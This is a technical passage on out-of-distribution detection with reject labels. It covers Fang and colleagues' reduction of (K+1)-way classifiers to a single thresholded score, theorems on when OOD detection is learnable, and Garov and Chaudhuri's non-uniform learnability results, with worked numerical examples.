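The theorems describe networks that have minimised their loss perfectly, but Bitterwolf and colleagues note that training may approach this ideal extremely slowly. The experiments show that real networks can be far from it. In theory, energy fine-tuning, the reject label and the shared discriminator should all rank inputs in the same order under s1. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, however, energy fine-tuning accepted 39.48% of house numbers, the reject label 11.58% and the shared discriminator 10.77%. Energy fine-tuning was short, which may account for part of the gap. But when house numbers were the only outliers for CIFAR-10, the reject label had an average AUROC of 83.6% and the shared discriminator 58.5% with the same score, although both had trained equally long on the same loss.

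The theory also allows an ideal network to predict anything for an input with zero density among both ID inputs and training outliers, because the formula for p(i|x) becomes zero divided by zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend outliers that cover the whole input space. A finite number of pictures can cover it only loosely, and a network's behaviour between and beyond them depends on its design and training.

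Even where p(i|x) has a definite value, s1 is optimal only for OOD inputs distributed like the training outliers. Every detector's performance depends to some extent on the OOD distribution. A theorem in *GradPCA* (2025) states that for any fixed detector and ID distribution, some OOD distribution reduces the detector to guessing. One can construct such a distribution by placing OOD inputs where the detector accepts them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) gives an upper bound on the error of detectors trained on outliers. One term in the bound measures the mismatch between those outliers and real OOD inputs, and it does not shrink as the number of training examples grows. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, outlier exposure improved detection on most test sets with new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs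 used as outliers.

For users who don't know what OOD inputs to expect, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2, with either a reject label or a shared discriminator, as the safest choice. They recommend it to avoid bad failures, although s1 does slightly better on average than s2 for the reject label over the five settings. Unlike s3, s2 can separate the coins from the poker chips, and it still uses the classifier's confidence when poor outliers make s1 unreliable. It is also a natural choice when accepting a misclassified ID input is itself harmful.

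Bitterwolf and colleagues leave open whether s2 is ever fundamentally worse than s3. In a narrow sense it must be, because the two scores rank some inputs differently. If input D in the table of four were the only ID input and C the only OOD input, only s3 would rank them correctly. This would require a discriminator that is certain an OOD input is ID and doubts that an ID input is, so that only the classifier's confidence separates the two correctly. They had no realistic example of this kind to set against the euro coins.

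## The reduction to one thresholded coordinate, 2022 to 2024

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared ways of ranking inputs with a reject label. The simplest way to use the label is the argmax rule, which needs no ranking: a classifier rejects an input when the reject label has the largest of the K+1 logits. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, an Outstanding Paper at NeurIPS 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues studied when an algorithm can learn a good classifier of this kind from ID examples alone. Their impossibility theorems depend on which inputs a classifier accepts, regardless of the known class it assigns them, so they had to reduce the (K+1)-way decision to a two-way choice between accepting and rejecting. In the longer journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they proved as Lemma 19 that thresholding a single number is enough to make this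 choice.

### Merging the known classes

Replace the labels 1 to K with "ID" and the label K+1 with "OOD". To find out which of the two an input receives, subtract the reject logit from each class logit, set negative results to zero, and add up what remains:

g(x) = max(f_1 − f_(K+1), 0) + … + max(f_K − f_(K+1), 0)

The input is ID exactly when g(x) is above 0.

For example, three known classes might have logits of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, with a reject logit of 1.2. The differences are then 0.8, −0.7 and −2.2, so g is 0.8 and the classifier accepts the input. Raising the reject logit to 3.0 makes all three differences negative, so g is 0 and the classifier rejects the input.

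To prove the equivalence, first suppose g(x) is above 0. Then at least one term of the sum is positive, so some class logit exceeds the reject logit and the argmax is a known class. Conversely, suppose the argmax is a known class k and the reject label wins all ties. Then f_k is strictly larger than f_(K+1), so the k-th term is positive. No term is negative, so g(x) is above 0.

Fang and colleagues build g out of the parts of a neural network. They write the K+1 logits as a column f and multiply it by a matrix B, which does the subtraction. For three known classes, with semicolons between the rows,

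B = [1, 0, 0, −1; 0, 1, 0, −1; 0, 0, 1, −1; 0, 0, 0, 0]

In the example, B turns the logits 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 and 1.2 into 0.8, −0.7, −2.2 and 0. A layer of ReLU units then sets the negative entries to zero, which leaves 0.8, 0, 0 and 0. A second matrix,

M = [1, 1, 1, 0; 0, 0, 0, 1]

adds up the first three entries and copies the fourth. The result is the pair (0.8, 0), or in general (g(x), 0). The two-way classifier answers "ID" if the first number is larger and "OOD" otherwise. (The paper's definition of this classifier has "arg min", which would reverse every answer with g above 0. The proof uses "arg max", which is correct.)

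The subtraction can be built into the network's last layer. That layer already multiplies its features by a matrix of weights and adds constants, and multiplying the weights and constants by B gives another last layer of the same size. Only the ReLU step and the multiplication by M after it are new. This explains why Fang and colleagues add up the positive differences, which takes one layer, although the largest difference would give the same decision. ReLU units can compute the larger of two numbers, since max(a, b) = a + max(b − a, 0), but finding the largest of K numbers by such pairwise comparisons takes several layers.

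### Why the reject label must win ties

A known class and the reject label can share the largest logit, as when the class logits are 1, 0 and 0 and the reject logit is 1. All the differences are then zero or negative, so g is 0 and the two-way classifier rejects the input. Many programs break ties in favour of the first label. Since the reject label comes last, such a program would accept the input and disagree with the two-way classifier.

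Changing the threshold on g doesn't help. An input with class logits −5, −5 and −5 and a reject logit of 1 also has g = 0, and the argmax rule rejects it however ties are handled. If a tie meant acceptance, the two inputs would need different answers despite having the same g, so no rule based on g could reproduce the argmax. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, make the convention explicit by rejecting whenever the reject logit is at least as large as every class logit.

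Exact ties are rare in a trained network, but the lemma covers every setting of the weights. If all the weights and constants in the last layer are zero, all K+1 logits are zero for every input, and the tie-breaking convention determines whether the network rejects everything or nothing.

### Splitting the classifier in two

The second half of Lemma 19 recovers the class labels. Deleting the reject logit from the last layer leaves K logits, which form an ordinary K-way classifier. The combined classifier outputs K+1 if g(x) is 0 and the K-way classifier's label otherwise. This reproduces the original classifier on every input. When g(x) is above 0, the largest of all K+1 logits belongs to a known class, so deleting the reject logit doesn't change which logit is largest.

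Every (K+1)-way classifier therefore splits into a K-way classifier and a two-way one. The converse fails because the combined family can pair any K-way classifier with any two-way one, even if they share no weights. For example, consider a (K+1)-way network with one numerical input x, one hidden ReLU unit and two known classes. Its three logits are straight-line functions of the hidden unit's output, which never changes direction as x increases, so label 1 can win on at most one unbroken interval. A separate two-way ReLU network can accept below 1, reject from 1 to 3 and accept above 3 by accepting when max(1 − t, 0) + max(t − 3, 0) is positive, where t = max(x, 0) is the hidden unit's output. Paired with a K-way classifier that always answers 1, it gives label 1 on two separate intervals, which a single (K+1)-way network with one hidden unit cannot do.

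Mao and colleagues give a more natural example. They study classifiers that may decline to answer for a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule, and compare an added label with a separate function, the rejector, that rejects when its value is zero or below. In their example, the inputs are points in a disc divided by a line. On one side, coin flips determine the two class labels. On the other, a second line separates the classes perfectly. If the penalty for declining is less than half the penalty for an error, the best policy is to reject everything on the coin-flip side and use the second line to classify the rest. A linear classifier with a linear rejector can implement this policy, but a model with three linear logits, one for each class and one for the added label, cannot.

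Their argument assumes the second class's logit is minus the first's, but the conclusion holds for any three linear logits if the two lines cross inside the disc. Let u and v be the horizontal and vertical coordinates. Suppose the classifier should reject when u ≤ 0, and otherwise answer 1 when v is positive and 2 when v is negative. Then f_1 − f_3 must be positive in the upper right quarter and at most zero wherever u ≤ 0. A linear function can only do this if it is zero along the line u = 0, so f_1 − f_3 = a·u for some positive a. By the same reasoning, f_2 − f_3 = b·u. Subtracting gives f_1 − f_2 = (a − b)·u, which doesn't change sign where u > 0, so either one class would have the higher logit throughout that side or the two would tie everywhere.

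A slightly larger network solves the problem. With class logits v and −v, a reject logit of |v| − u is at least as large as both exactly when u ≤ 0, and two ReLU units can compute |v|. In general, one can turn any separate rejector r(x) into a reject logit by subtracting it from the largest class logit, but the resulting function is more complicated. On a finite set of possible inputs, the difference between the two families disappears once the network is large enough, because both then contain every possible classifier. Fang and colleagues use this fact in one of their positive results.

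Mao and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on three image datasets, which tests whether the extra freedom helps in practice. The table gives the average penalty per image, in percent, where an error counts as 1 and a rejection counts as a fixed amount below 1. The first two columns show classifiers with an added label, trained with the losses published by Mozannar and Sontag and by Cao and colleagues.

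| Dataset | Added label, Mozannar and Sontag's loss | Added label, Cao and colleagues' loss | Separate rejector, trained with the classifier | Separate rejector, trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1.61 | 2.16 | 2.22 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.48 | 3.62 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.40 | 14.99 | 14.99 | 9.23 |

A separate rejector gives the best result on all three datasets, but only when it is trained after the classifier. When the two are trained together, the rejector is just as flexible but does no better than an added label trained with Cao and colleagues' loss. The order of training and the choice of loss therefore seem to matter more than the rejector's extra flexibility. All the images came from known classes, so the experiment doesn't show which design is better at rejecting images from unknown classes.

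With many classes, researchers have long found it much harder to devise a training loss that provably leads to the best decisions for a separate rejector than for an added label. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces this difficulty to the same difference between the two designs.

### The size of the binary family

Lemma 19 also includes the fact that the two-way classifiers have a finite VC dimension, which Fang and colleagues needed for their impossibility theorems. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a family of two-way classifiers is. A set of m inputs can be marked "accept" or "reject" in 2^m ways, and the family shatters the set if it contains a classifier for every one of these markings. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter, or infinite if there is no largest.

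The earlier network with one input and one hidden ReLU unit has a VC dimension of 2 if it has a single output and accepts an input when that output is above zero. The output is flat on one side of a bend and a straight line on the other, so it crosses zero at most once. The network can produce all four combinations of accept and reject for any two different inputs. For any three, it cannot accept the outer two and reject the middle one, because its output would have to cross zero twice. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) gives a VC dimension of W + 1 for W hidden units.

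The result for one input already shows that the size of the network has to be fixed, because a network that could add hidden units without limit during training could shatter sets of any size. The general bounds come from *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017), in which Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with W weights and L layers has a VC dimension of at most a constant times W·L·log W. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that these bounds also require the size of the network to be fixed.

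This bound applies to the two-way classifiers because of how Fang and colleagues built them. The ReLU step and the matrix M turn a network with K+1 outputs into a ReLU network with one more layer and two outputs. Subtracting the second output from the first gives a single output that is above zero exactly when the classifier answers "ID". All the two-way classifiers therefore belong to one family of ReLU networks with a fixed architecture. Part of a family can't shatter a set that the whole family can't, so the two-way classifiers also have finite VC dimension. The same bound holds for the classifiers obtained by merging the labels of a (K+1)-way network, since they are among the two-way classifiers.

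For example, with two inputs, ten hidden units and three known classes, the network that computes g has ten ReLU units, then three more for the differences, then one output, with 67 weights and constants in total. Bartlett and colleagues' detailed formula gives a VC dimension of at most 1,672. The true value is probably far lower, but the impossibility theorems only require the VC dimension to be finite.

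### What g leaves out

The lemma preserves every decision but not the order of the inputs, because all rejected inputs have g = 0, whether the reject label's margin was narrow or wide.

Suppose that at most one class logit exceeds the reject logit for any input, and call the largest class logit minus the reject logit the margin. Four ID inputs have margins of 3, 1, −1 and −2, and four OOD inputs have margins of 0.5, −3, −4 and −5. The ID input has the larger margin in 14 of the 16 ID-OOD pairs, so ranking by margin gives an AUROC of 0.88. Under g, negative margins become 0, so the ID scores are 3, 1, 0 and 0 and the OOD scores are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. This ties six pairs and lowers the AUROC to 0.69.

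The effect on FPR95 is worse. With ID as the positive class, the detector has to accept all four ID inputs. A threshold of −2 on the margin does this and also accepts one of the four OOD inputs. On g, the threshold has to be 0, which accepts all four OOD inputs. In any network whose argmax rule rejects more than 5% of ID inputs, accepting 95% of them requires a threshold of 0 on g, so FPR95 is 100% however good the network's logits are.

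g ranks accepted inputs oddly because it adds up the margins of all the classes that beat the reject label. Suppose the reject logit is 0 and two inputs have class logits of 3, −1 and −1 and of 1.8, 1.8 and 1.8. Then g is 3 for the first input and 5.4 for the second, so it ranks the second higher. Their reject probabilities, 0.046 and 0.052, rank the first higher.

g would also be a poor training target on its own. If the network wrongly rejects an ID example by more than a tiny margin, a small change to the weights leaves g at 0, so gradient descent has no direction in which to adjust them.

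The lemma is about the sets of inputs that a network accepts, so none of this is a fault in it. For their AUROC results, Fang and colleagues use functions that give each input a number, and they note that perfect classification does not imply perfect AUROC. For example, suppose a network with a reject label gives an ID input class logits of 2, −9 and −9 and a reject logit of 1.9, and gives an OOD input class logits of 1, 1 and 1 and a reject logit of 1.5. The argmax rule gets both right. But the reject probability is 0.475 for the ID input and 0.355 for the OOD input, so ranking by reject probability puts them in the wrong order and gives an AUROC of 0 on this pair.

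### Argmax against a probability threshold

The argmax rule differs from the rule that Thulasidasan and colleagues used, which rejects an input when p_(K+1) ≥ δ. In the same pair of inputs, argmax rejects the OOD input with three class logits of 1, because its reject logit is the largest of the four. At δ = 0.5, the threshold rule accepts that input, because the three classes have a probability of 0.215 each, or 0.645 together, which leaves only 0.355 for the reject label.

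The two rules can disagree at δ = 0.5 only when p_(K+1) is between 1/(K+1) and 1/2. If the argmax rule rejects, no known class is more probable than the reject label, so p_(K+1) must be at least 1/(K+1) because the K+1 probabilities add up to one. Both rules therefore accept any input with p_(K+1) below 1/(K+1). If p_(K+1) is at least 1/2, the known classes share at most 1/2, so none is more probable than the reject label and both rules reject.

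Between these limits, the argmax depends on how the known classes share the remaining probability. With K = 10 and a reject probability of 0.3, the argmax rule accepts if one class has the other 0.7, but rejects if all ten classes have 0.07 each. The threshold of one half accepts everywhere in this range, so the rules disagree only when the argmax rule rejects and the threshold accepts. The range runs from 0.09 to 0.5 for ten classes and from 0.01 to 0.5 for a hundred. With only one known class, the range is empty and the rules are identical.

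With two or more known classes, no value of δ makes the threshold always agree with the argmax rule. If δ is 1/(K+1) or less, the threshold rejects everything that the argmax rule rejects, and usually more. If δ is 1/2 or more, the reverse is true. In between, each rule can reject inputs that the other accepts. At δ = 0.4, for example, the threshold gets both inputs of the earlier pair wrong.

The formulas are nevertheless closely related. Dividing the softmax denominator by exp(f_(K+1)) gives

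1/p_(K+1) − 1 = exp(f_1 − f_(K+1)) + … + exp(f_K − f_(K+1))

This is g with the exponential in place of max(·, 0). Both expressions sum one term per class, which depends only on how far that class scores above or below the reject label. The exponential is never zero, so classes that score below the reject label still contribute. Three classes just below the reject label can have a higher combined probability than it does, but they add nothing to g.

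The argmax rule compares the reject logit with the largest class logit. By the energy identity, a threshold of one half on the reject probability compares the reject logit with the energy score, which exceeds the largest class logit by at most log K.

Both rules are reasonable, but they serve different aims. Suppose an ideal network receives an input that has a 0.6 probability of being in-distribution, split equally among three classes. It outputs 0.2 for each of these classes and 0.4 for the reject label. Rejecting the input gives the best chance of choosing the correct label out of K+1, since it is right 40% of the time and any single class is right only 20% of the time. If the aim is only to decide whether the input is in-distribution, accepting it is better, since that is right 60% of the time. The argmax rule therefore treats an in-distribution input with an unclear class partly like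 an unknown one, which may or may not suit the application.

Lemma 19 also doesn't cover fixed thresholds on the reject probability, softmax confidence or energy. These scores use exponentials, which are not piecewise linear, so the argument from ReLU networks doesn't apply. Fang and colleagues treat softmax and energy thresholds as a separate kind of detector, and cite theorems by Bartlett and Maass to show that these also have a finite VC dimension.

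### The reject logit and the largest margin

The reject logit f_(K+1) is not a reliable score by itself. The softmax and the training loss depend only on the differences between logits, so a network can add 50 to all K+1 logits for some inputs and not for others, which makes the order of their reject logits meaningless.

In the equivalent network whose reject logit is fixed at 0, ranking inputs by that logit gives an AUROC of 0.5. The reject logit may still work reasonably well in a particular trained network, but the (K+1)-class loss doesn't guarantee it.

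The largest margin avoids this problem:

m(x) = max(f_1, …, f_K) − f_(K+1)

Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the margin m(x) unchanged, and the argmax rule rejects exactly when m(x) ≤ 0. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, the margin is the separate rejector that corresponds to an added label. g lies between m and K times m when m is positive, and is 0 otherwise. The margin therefore gives the same decisions as g and also ranks the rejected inputs.

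In terms of probabilities, m is the logarithm of the ratio of the largest class probability to the reject probability. Delić and colleagues' outlier score uses the difference between the same two probabilities, so it also changes sign where the argmax switches between a class and the reject label, but it can rank inputs differently. An input with probabilities of 0.50 for the best class and 0.10 for rejection has a larger difference but a smaller ratio than an input with 0.09 and 0.01.

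For an ideal network, with p(i|x) as the probability that x is in-distribution and c(x) as the largest class probability given that it is,

m(x) = log(p(i|x) / (1 − p(i|x))) + log c(x)

The margin thus combines the discriminator's log-odds with the certainty about the class, much as the product p(i|x)·c(x) does. Changing the share of outliers in training only shifts the log-odds by a constant, so it doesn't affect how the margin ranks inputs, though it can affect how the product ranks them. In theory, the reject probability is still the best score for OOD inputs distributed like the training outliers.

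The table compares the four candidates on four inputs. Each column heading gives three class logits, then the reject logit. The reject logit and reject probability are higher for inputs that look out-of-distribution, and the other two candidates are lower.

| Candidate | 2.0, 0.5, −1.0; 1.2 | 52.0, 50.5, 49.0; 51.2 | 1, 1, 1; 1.5 | −1, −2, −3; 1.5 | Same decisions as argmax? | Useful order among rejected inputs? |
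|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject logit, f_(K+1) | 1.2 | 51.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No | Not guaranteed, since a shift of all logits changes it |
| Reject probability, p_(K+1) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.355 | 0.89 | At a threshold of 1/2, except possibly between 1/(K+1) and 1/2 | Yes |
| Largest margin, m | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −2.5 | Yes, rejecting at m ≤ 0 | Yes |
| Sum of positive margins, g | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Yes, rejecting at g = 0 | No, all are tied at 0 |

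## What can be learned without outlier examples, 2022 to 2025

Without outliers, no training example has the reject label. Fang and colleagues' results for this case are mostly negative, and they apply equally to reject labels, softmax confidence and energy scores.

### The learning problem

The algorithm receives n labelled ID examples and returns a classifier from a fixed family, such as all (K+1)-way ReLU networks of one size. Each test input is OOD with probability α and ID otherwise. A classifier h then has the average loss

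R_α(h) = (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h)

where R_in(h) is its average loss on ID inputs and R_out(h) is its average loss on OOD inputs, for which the only right answer is K+1. Unless stated otherwise, every mistake in the examples below costs 1, so these losses are error rates.

The theory also fixes in advance which pairs of an ID and an OOD distribution may occur. OOD detection is learnable for these pairs if there is a single algorithm whose loss, averaged over random training samples, exceeds the lowest loss in the family by at most ε(n) for every allowed pair and every α from 0 to 1. The margin ε(n) must shrink to zero as the number of training samples n grows, and it can't depend on the pair.

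The definition extends probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of when training data are sufficient, which assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Under the extended definition, the algorithm receives no OOD inputs and doesn't know α, so it has to return one classifier that does well with every OOD distribution that might accompany the ID data. That classifier only has to match the best one in the family, which may be far from perfect. For example, a family whose only classifier rejects everything is trivially learnable.

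### The linear condition

Since the training sample contains only ID inputs, the returned classifier doesn't depend on α. If you plot its average loss against α, you get a straight line. For a successful algorithm, these lines approach the lowest loss in the family as n grows, so the lowest loss must itself be a straight line in α. Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition:

lowest R_α = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out

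It holds exactly when the family contains classifiers that come arbitrarily close to the lowest ID loss and the lowest OOD loss at the same time.

The linear condition can fail when ID and OOD inputs overlap. In the simplest case, both distributions consist of the same single input x, whose correct label is 1 when it is in-distribution. A classifier that answers 1 makes no errors on ID inputs, and one that rejects x makes none on OOD inputs, so each error rate can be zero separately. But a single classifier has to treat x the same way every time. Answering 1 gives a mixed error rate of α and rejecting gives 1 − α, so the lowest possible rate is min(α, 1 − α), while the linear condition requires it to be zero.

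More training data would not help, because every example is the same x with the label 1. If the algorithm accepts x with probability q, its error rate exceeds the lowest possible by 0.8(1 − q) when α is 0.1, and by 0.8q when α is 0.9. For any q, at least one of these differences is 0.4 or more.

By Theorem 4, if every pair of distributions is allowed, OOD detection is not learnable for any family in which one classifier accepts some input and another rejects it, regardless of network size. The whole proof is the case in which both distributions consist of that input.

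With only one known class, any overlap between an allowed pair makes OOD detection unlearnable for neural networks. A network can avoid ID errors by accepting everything or OOD errors by rejecting everything, but it can't avoid both where the two kinds of input overlap. Fang and colleagues conjecture that there are exceptions with more classes. Chow's loss provides one. Suppose an ID input x is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, a wrong label has a loss of 1, and rejecting an ID input has a loss of 0.2. Choosing either class for x then has an expected loss of 0.5, so rejecting it is better. Rejecting an OOD input has no loss, so rejection is best for both kinds of input and the linear condition holds.

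Ranking inputs instead of classifying them removes α from the problem, but overlap still limits performance. Suppose the ID inputs are x and x′, equally often, and the OOD inputs are either always x or always x′. Scoring x′ above x gives an AUROC of 0.75 if the OOD inputs are always x, but 0.25 if they are always x′. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can average more than 0.5 over the two.

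If only one pair is allowed, the linear condition is sufficient as well as necessary, because the algorithm may depend on which pairs are allowed. The proof uses an algorithm that ignores its training data and returns a classifier chosen in advance for that pair. The impossibility theorems only rule out an algorithm that works for every allowed pair, so a detector that separates CIFAR-10 from house numbers doesn't contradict them. The theorems also don't apply to detectors trained on outliers, which Fang and colleagues leave out because suitable outliers may not be available.

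### Disjoint supports

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs where it has any probability. If the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, the two distributions don't overlap and a perfect detector exists. A network of fixed size may still be unable to represent it, and Theorem 5 shows that this can make learning impossible. The theorem makes three assumptions about the family:

- For every input, some classifier in the family rejects it.
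- The accept-or-reject decisions have a finite VC dimension.
- There is no limit to how many inputs a single classifier can accept.

OOD detection is then not learnable over all pairs with disjoint supports.

The earlier network, with one numerical input, one hidden ReLU unit and a VC dimension of 2, cannot accept 1 and 3 while rejecting 2. Suppose the ID inputs are 1 and 3, equally common and from a single class, and every OOD input is 2. Accepting everything gives no ID errors, and rejecting everything gives no OOD errors, so the linear condition holds only if the lowest mixed error rate is 0. But the lowest rate is the smaller of α, from accepting all three inputs, and (1 − α)/2, from accepting only 1 or only 3. At α = 1/3, it is 1/3.

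A larger network can handle these three inputs, but its VC dimension v is also finite, and a similar argument works with v + 2 inputs that one classifier accepts. The family cannot accept and reject these inputs in every possible combination, and at least one missing combination accepts some and rejects others. Let the inputs accepted in this combination be ID, with the labels that the first classifier gives them, and the rest be OOD. The ID error rate can be zero, and for each OOD input, some classifier rejects it. The straight-line argument also applies to mixtures of several OOD distributions, so if OOD detection were learnable, a single classifier would have to get all these inputs right and so produce the missing combination, which is impossible.

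A finite VC dimension guarantees learnability in ordinary supervised learning, but here it contributes to the failure. A family with limited flexibility cannot minimize ID and OOD errors at the same time, and the best trade-off between them depends on α and on OOD inputs that are absent from training.

This theorem's first assumption holds for networks of fixed size with a reject label, because their accept-or-reject decisions have finite VC dimension by Lemma 19. The family also contains one classifier that rejects everything and another that accepts everything, because if all the weights in the last layer are zero, the logits equal that layer's constants and every input receives the label with the largest constant. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, all three assumptions hold, and no fixed architecture can learn OOD detection for all pairs with disjoint supports. The same argument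 applies to thresholds on softmax confidence and energy, because constant logits can put every input above the threshold or every input below it.

A similar theorem holds for AUROC, assuming that for every input, some score in the family ranks that input below all others. If the comparisons "x scores higher than x′" have VC dimension d, learning is impossible once there are at least (28d + 14)·log(14d + 7) possible inputs. For d = 10, the threshold is only 1,468 inputs.

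### Finite input spaces

The conclusion reverses if the input space is finite. Theorem 14 covers the argmax rule with a reject label and thresholds on the energy score and on softmax confidence, with or without ODIN's temperature. For each of these detectors, some architecture can learn OOD detection for all pairs with disjoint supports if and only if the input space is finite. If it is finite, every sufficiently large architecture can. The theorem assumes that the loss for rejecting an ID input is at least as large as the loss for assigning it the wrong class, which excludes the losses in the Chow example.

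On a finite set of inputs, a large enough ReLU network can represent every possible classifier, so the algorithm can memorise the training inputs and reject all others. It never accepts an OOD input, because the ID and OOD supports are disjoint. It wrongly rejects ID inputs that did not appear in training, but with N possible inputs and n training examples, their total probability averages at most N/(2.718n), which goes to zero as n grows.

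Digital images are finite in number, so the theorem formally applies to them, but it is of little practical use. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^7,398 possible images. Bringing the bound below 5% would take more than seven times that many training examples. The network would also have to be impossibly large, because by the argument for Theorem 5, a family that can accept all N inputs is learnable only if its VC dimension is at least N − 1.

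Fang and colleagues regard Theorem 14 as theoretical support for softmax confidence, ODIN and the energy score. The support is weak, because the theorem only shows that some algorithm succeeds with some network, and the algorithm in the proof memorises its inputs. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary training with cross-entropy. It also gives the same result for every score, so it doesn't help in choosing among them.

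### Restricting the distributions

OOD detection can also be learnable when the input space is bounded and there are only finitely many possible ID distributions. Theorem 11 shows that it is learnable in this setting exactly when a compatibility condition holds, meaning that for each ID distribution, some classifier is nearly best both on it and on every OOD distribution that may accompany it. Because there are finitely many candidates, the algorithm can identify the ID distribution from enough training data and return a classifier chosen in advance for it. The algorithm's excess loss can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n.

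Fang and colleagues consider this case realistic because researchers work with a finite number of datasets, such as CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. But the algorithm may use advance knowledge of which OOD distributions can accompany each dataset, and the builder of a real detector doesn't have this knowledge.

Theorem 12 instead assumes that ID and OOD inputs together fill a known region of finite volume. The probability density of an equal mixture of the two must lie between 1/b and b throughout the region, for some fixed b. The family must also contain a perfect classifier for every allowed pair and have a finite Natarajan dimension, which generalizes the VC dimension to more than two labels.

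A simple algorithm shows why these assumptions help. Among the classifiers that make no mistakes on the training data, it chooses the one that accepts the smallest volume. With enough data, this classifier's ID error rate is at most a small ε. The ID density is at least 2/b wherever ID inputs occur, so the classifier rejects an ID volume of at most εb/2. It accepts no more volume than a perfect classifier, which accepts exactly the ID volume, so the OOD volume it wrongly accepts is also at most εb/2. The OOD density is at most 2b, so the OOD error rate is at most b²ε. With b = 3 and an ID error rate of 0.1%, for example, the OOD error rate is at most 0.9%.

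Here, the known region replaces training outliers, since anything in it that is not ID must be OOD. Real OOD data rarely fill such a region. House numbers, for example, are a tiny fraction of the images that are not CIFAR-10 pictures.

A more practical positive result assumes that every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every ID input. If the input space is also bounded and closed, and the known classes are learnable in the ordinary way, a detector can learn OOD detection by rejecting inputs far from all training examples. Fang and colleagues call this case far OOD, but τ is a geometric distance, so the term may not match the far groups in benchmarks. They leave near OOD open because some near-OOD inputs may overlap with the ID data.

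### Sample sizes that depend on the distribution

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, suspected that the theory was too pessimistic because it requires one sample size to work for every allowed pair, a requirement they call uniform learnability. Under their weaker notion, non-uniform learnability, the algorithm may draw as many ID examples as it needs, and that number can depend on the ID distribution. It must eventually stop and, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a detector whose error rate is within ε of the lowest.

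They leave out the class labels and assume that α is known. Knowing α makes no difference when a perfect detector exists, because a small enough mixed error rate forces both the in-distribution and OOD error rates to be small. For example, if α is 0.1 and the mixed error rate is at most 0.5%, the OOD error rate is at most 5%. They also let the algorithm accept any set of inputs as in-distribution, so network size no longer limits it. If the supports are disjoint, combining the resulting detector with a separately trained classifier recovers the K+1 labels.

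Their basic method, the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure, considers every allowed pair that could have produced the training sample. It accepts an input only if the input is outside the OOD support in every such pair, so it never accepts an OOD input. Suppose the training inputs are the numbers 2, 5 and 9. If OOD inputs are always more than 1 away from ID inputs, the procedure accepts everything from 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 8 to 10. If the ID support has to be convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its points, the procedure accepts everything from 2 to 9. If the supports only have to be disjoint, it accepts only 2, 5 and 9.

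The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results for inputs with n numerical coordinates.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | If the ID support has bounded width |
| Disjoint supports, ID or OOD density Hölder continuous | Yes | If the ID support has bounded width |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support | Not for n ≥ 2 | Not for n ≥ 2 |
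| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, ID distribution has a density | Yes | Not for n ≥ 2, even with bounded width |

When the ID and OOD supports are more than τ apart, the algorithm accepts everything within τ of a training example. Its remaining errors are ID inputs farther than τ from every training example. If the ID support has bounded width, a limited number of small cells covers it, and the sample only needs an example in each cell that holds a substantial share of the probability. In the plane, fewer than 800 cells are enough for a support ten times as wide as τ, and about 155,000 examples then guarantee an error rate of at most 5% with probability 95%. The bound on the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the bound is about 10^9,353 at the same ratio of width to τ. Distance is therefore more promising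 in a network's feature space, where Garov and Chaudhuri note that ID and OOD inputs may also be well separated.

Without a limit on width, no sample size works for every pair. The ID distribution could be spread over a million points, each 2τ from the next, and a sample of a thousand would miss nearly all of them. The algorithm couldn't safely accept the unseen points, because any of them might be OOD. A larger sample would eventually cover nearly all the probability of this particular distribution, so OOD detection is still non-uniformly learnable.

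Hölder continuity makes some near OOD cases learnable because it limits how fast a density can change. Over a distance r, the density changes by at most C·r^γ, for fixed constants C and γ. Suppose the OOD density is Hölder continuous and the ID and OOD supports are disjoint. The OOD density is then zero at every ID input and low nearby. With one coordinate and C = γ = 1, the interval within 0.1 of an ID input contains at most 1% of the OOD probability. The algorithm can therefore accept small neighbourhoods of its training examples with little risk of accepting OOD inputs. If the ID density is Hölder continuous instead, it must fall to zero before the OOD support, and the algorithm accepts only regions where ID examples are dense.

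Even if the ID support is convex, the algorithm can reject most new ID inputs. Suppose 99% of the ID inputs lie on a circle and the other 1% lie inside it. Joining the training points on the circle with straight lines gives a polygon that touches the circle only at those points. The algorithm accepts only inputs in this polygon, so it rejects at least 99% of new ID inputs. This can't happen if the ID distribution has a density, because the boundary then has zero probability. But the probability can still be concentrated very close to the boundary, so no single sample size is enough for every such distribution.

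### A lower bound and a disproved conjecture

The result in the first row of the table is stronger than Theorem 5 because it allows any set of accepted inputs and any finite number of examples. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) for all pairs of distributions with disjoint supports. When 10% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 9%, while accepting every input guarantees an error rate of 10%.

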